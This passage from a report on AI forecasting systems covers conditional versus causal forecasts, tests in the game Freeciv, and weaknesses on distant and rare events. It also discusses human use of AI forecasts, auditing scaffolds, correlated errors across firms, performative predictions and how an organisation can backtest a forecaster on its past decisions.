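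Strategists usually want to know how their own choice affects the probability of an outcome. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander reports that in late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept of a conditional question. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought models were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts.

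Even a well-reasoned conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused disaster costing more than $1 billion. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause on training frontier models before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. The chance was higher with a pause because the model predicted that Congress would pass one only after a shock, which would make a disaster much more likely, not because it predicted that a pause would cause disasters.

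Invented figures can reproduce the effect. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance of happening, and Congress has a 50% chance of passing a pause if it happens and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't.

| Chance of a disaster | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| After a shock | 80% | 90% |
| Without a shock | 4% | 6% |
| Conditional forecast | 55% | 7% |
| Causal forecast | 5.5% | 7.7% |

The pause reduces the risk whether or not there is a shock, but the conditional forecast makes it look eight times as dangerous as having no pause. This is because two thirds of the cases with a pause also have a shock. The causal forecast, which is what a policymaker needs, keeps the chance of a shock at 2% for both options:

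0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 4% = 5.5%.

A machine could repeat this calculation for many background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people to work through. But the result will be wrong if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works.

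FutureSearch uses a simpler method. It tells its forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The company says this works when one specific person provides the context and will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse. These conditions hold for a foundation awarding a grant but not for Congress, and FutureSearch says it has not fixed the pause example. The company judged that the method works by reading the forecaster's reasoning. Accuracy on ordinary questions would not show that the causal forecasts are accurate.

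### Testing causes in a strategy game

Nobody can observe what would have happened in the real world after a different choice, but in a computer game, researchers can load an old save, change one thing and play on. For ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues did this in Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on *Civilization*. They either changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, then asked models about the altered game.

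All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered game better when they knew about the change. But in a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 without any condition to 0.360 when the condition was a change to a republic, much worse than always answering 50%. Its score was 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, so the conditional wording did not cause the decline. Opus may have misjudged the effects of the new government, or the altered game may have been harder to predict.

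These are small pilot tests, and the civilisations in the game are computer players that follow fixed rules. A real competitor might change its plans in response to a new strategy.

### Distant and rare events

In the same game, the nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for questions 210 turns ahead. The best model for short-range questions may also be a poor choice for long-range ones. When Merrill and colleagues asked for ranges of values in Freeciv, more capable models did better 30 turns ahead (a rank correlation of +0.67) but worse 210 turns ahead (−0.42). For measles outbreaks, more capable models lost their advantage after about eight weeks.

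The models also underestimated how badly things could go. At the longest horizons, a civilisation's treasury ended up below the model's 10th percentile about half the time, according to Lee and colleagues. A company that set its cash reserves using such forecasts would run short about five times as often as it planned.

Rare events create a different problem, because the Brier score barely penalizes errors about them. If an event has a 2% chance, forecasting 1% worsens the expected score by only 0.0001, even though it halves the estimate of expected loss. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark and still be useless for deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster.

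The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard that shows the median forecast of four frontier models for such risks. In September 2026, the median was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050. The models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, while human experts gave 2% on a similar question. A government that should act if the risk is above 3% would make opposite decisions depending on which of these two models it asked, and it has no record of similar past events to check which one is right.

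### The record on AI progress

Many organisations now need to plan for future AI systems, but forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares earlier forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
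| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

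According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that subject experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

Faster general progress would cause all of these misses, so they are not independent. Todd attributes them to AI progress speeding up in 2024, and many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that successful forecasts about AI have mostly been technical, but that what happens will increasingly depend on politics and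 economics, which are harder to predict.

This bias is hard to correct with a general instruction. In the epidemics and hyperinflations that Merrill and colleagues studied, capable models predicted that rapid growth would continue for longer than it did. But forecasters predicted that growth in AI would slow down sooner than it did. Telling a model to trust trends more would improve its forecasts about AI and make the others worse.

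General forecasting skill may also be no substitute for knowledge of a field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

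### People with an assistant

In most organisations, a person will read the AI's forecast and then decide. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how help from AI affects people's own forecasts. In November 2023, they asked 991 people recruited online to predict six numbers, such as the dollar's value in roubles at the end of the year and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December.

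Some participants could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on superforecasters' methods. Others had a version the researchers had told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older model that did not help with forecasting. The two GPT-4 assistants each improved accuracy by 23% over the control group. Without one unusual question, the gain was 43% for the superforecasting assistant and 28% for the overconfident one.

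The overconfident assistant probably helped because participants knew so little about the topics. One question asked for the computing power of the Bitcoin network in trillions of calculations per second, and almost any informed answer would beat a guess. This doesn't mean bad advice would help a finance director who already knows the subject. The study also had only six questions, and it measured forecasts, not decisions.

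Some organisations have built machine forecasts into their work. Bridgewater developed its own system, and Mantic has forecast the effects of 50 scenarios on every company in the S&P 500. Good Judgment uses AI to write questions and reports, but keeps people involved in every forecast for clients. It says that language models have not matched its superforecasters in a small sample of client work.

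An organisation that only reads an AI's final forecast may also lose the benefit of discussing what could happen. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) argues that planning exercises are valuable partly because they make experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. A manager who has debated why a supplier might fail is probably better prepared if it does.

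People may also ignore a forecast they dislike. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement was putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and Alexander decided the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. That may be right, but anyone could give the same reason for dismissing an unwelcome forecast.

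### Who gets an advantage?

If general models already have forecasting skill, any organisation can get it by paying for a frontier model and building a good scaffold. Liptay and colleagues' elaborate system cost $1.68 per question. Averaging four forecasts from general agents scored 0.125, closing almost half the gap between the best single agent and the elaborate system. Any lead would be short-lived, since a good scaffold gives perhaps the same improvement as six to nine months of model progress.

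In trading, such a lead can disappear quickly. One founder told Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the system had taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were competing for the rest. When everyone has an equally good forecaster, an organisation can still gain from information that others lack or from asking a question first.

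If forecasting skill has to come from training, it will be strongest where many questions resolve quickly and publicly, as with share prices and elections. Strategic decisions provide far less data. A company that makes 20 major decisions a year would need 40 years to collect 800 outcomes, and it never learns how a merger it rejected would have turned out. Few of its decisions have a market price that a model could train on in place of outcomes.

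The company would have to hope that lessons from public questions carry over to its private ones, and some might. Thousands of public ultimatums and product announcements could teach a model how often people follow through, which the Opus agent misjudged in Nigeria, but they would teach it less about whether a particular rival will follow through.

The evidence so far suggests that general models already have most of the skill, and that fine-tuning mainly helps them apply it more consistently. Most organisations should therefore start with a scaffold. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a bank or insurer that asks thousands of similar questions and soon learns the answers.

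### What can an auditor check?

A board that spends money based on a forecast may later want to know how the model arrived at it. That is easier to trace through a scaffold than through the model's weights.

| What an auditor might ask | Scaffold | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| What information went into the forecast? | The log lists every search and page | Nobody can list what the model drew on from its training |
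| Which part caused a mistake? | Developers can replace one step and run the forecast again | Developers can compare forecasts from before and after training |
| Can we reproduce the forecast next year? | Only if the same model is still available | Yes, if the organisation keeps a copy of the weights and the evidence |

In the Brazilian case, a developer could see from the log that the Opus agent had made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, and none about the climate summit. The developer could then add a step that prompts the agent to consider why the people involved might act now. But in a second run, the agent found information about the summit and still raised its forecast only to 35%. That error came from how the model weighed the evidence, so better search would not have fixed it. A scaffold is therefore only partly open to inspection, because the model inside it still makes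 the judgments.

Developers can make more of the process visible. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* combines forecasts from several sources with explicit weights, so an auditor can see how much the language model contributed. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) treats an agent's choice to search, reason or rely on an outside estimate as behaviour that researchers can observe and test. These tests also work on a fine-tuned model, because they only require observing what it does.

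### When everyone asks the same model

Companies that use the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas companies that consult independent analysts will usually make different ones. Shared errors make extra forecasts less useful. If the errors of ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.7, averaging them helps only as much as averaging 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4, independent forecasts. Shared errors can also harm a whole industry. If every manufacturer decides that it doesn't need a second supplier, nobody will have spare capacity when the first one fails.

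Running one model repeatedly does not protect against this. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 questions that had been difficult for an earlier model. On 45% of the questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. This figure overstates the problem, since some of the outcomes would probably have surprised any forecaster.

Different products may also agree because they use similar models and sources. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, which makes the agreement more reassuring, but nobody will know the answer for years. The fivefold range on the risk dashboard shows that models can disagree widely.

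Markets can spread errors too. According to Good Judgment, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders became much too confident that US interest rates would stop rising, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts. The company argues that an AI that relies on market prices will repeat such mistakes. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and chose the example, but an organisation can test for the problem by running its AI forecaster with and without access to market prices.

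In the 991-person experiment, hundreds of people used the same model, and the researchers found no consistent evidence that this made the combined forecast worse. But the experiment's six forecasting questions are too few to rule out harm, and those participants wrote their own questions to the model and made their own forecasts. Companies that feed a model's probability directly into their plans would have fewer sources of variation between their forecasts.

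### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose the manufacturer from the first example will sign the second contract whenever the forecast is above 10%. Production has a 13% chance of halting without the contract and no chance of halting with it. Every possible forecast is then wrong, because any forecast above 10% leads the company to sign, which makes the true chance zero, and any forecast of 10% or below leads it not to sign, which leaves the true chance at 13%.

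*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that conditioning the forecast on the action can solve this problem. A forecast of "13% without the contract and 0% with it" is correct whatever the company decides. This works if the forecast affects production only through the company's decision, and if nothing else influences both the decision and production. The method would fail if the supplier saw the forecast and started looking for other customers.

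Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. If a widely trusted model gives a bank a high chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Harford worries about accurate forecasts from systems controlled by very powerful companies, because a prediction can be an attempt to shape the future. A forecaster whose clients act on its forecasts could build an excellent record partly through its influence.

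### Testing a forecaster on past decisions

An organisation can find out whether a forecaster would have helped it by using its own records:

1. List past decisions, including decisions not to act, and write down the questions on which they depended, such as whether a regulator would approve a product by a certain date. The person writing the questions should work from documents of the time and not know the outcomes.
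2. Keep only questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, and give the model only material saved before each decision. Liptay and colleagues saw signs that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, already knew about some of their events from late 2025.
3. Compare the full system with a single call to a frontier model, the base rate, the estimates staff made at the time and, where one existed, the market price. Dominus found that most entries on ForecastBench did worse than the price.
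4. Calculate what each forecaster's advice would have cost, as well as its Brier score.

The last step can change the ranking. In this invented example, a company faced 40 decisions like the manufacturer's, and without protection, production would have halted in six of them.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% in 12 cases, including 5 of the halts; 2% in the rest | 0.111 | $220 million |
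| Bold | 80% in 5 cases, including 3 of the halts; 5% in the rest | 0.105 | $350 million |
| Always protect | – | – | $400 million |
| Never protect | – | – | $600 million |

The bold forecaster has the better Brier score, but following its advice costs $130 million more because it misses three halts instead of one. With so few halts, the difference between one miss and three could easily be luck. A test of this size can reveal large, repeated mistakes, but it can't show which of two good forecasters is better.

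The organisation should separately analyse the cases where it acted on a warning, because if it protected itself and nothing happened, the warning may still have been right. In those cases it can check something its action didn't affect, such as whether the original supplier stopped delivering.

A few other tests don't require known outcomes. The organisation can run each question several times, and with models from different companies, to see whether the decision changes. It can add a condition that should make no difference, as Lee and colleagues did, and check that the forecast stays about the same. For conditional forecasts, it can ask whether the model is describing the effects of the decision or the kind of situation that would lead to it.

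Paleka et al. warn that even a clean backtest may not predict performance on real questions. The organisation should also have the system forecast the outcomes of its next decisions, record the probabilities before anyone acts, and later compare them with what happened and what its staff expected.
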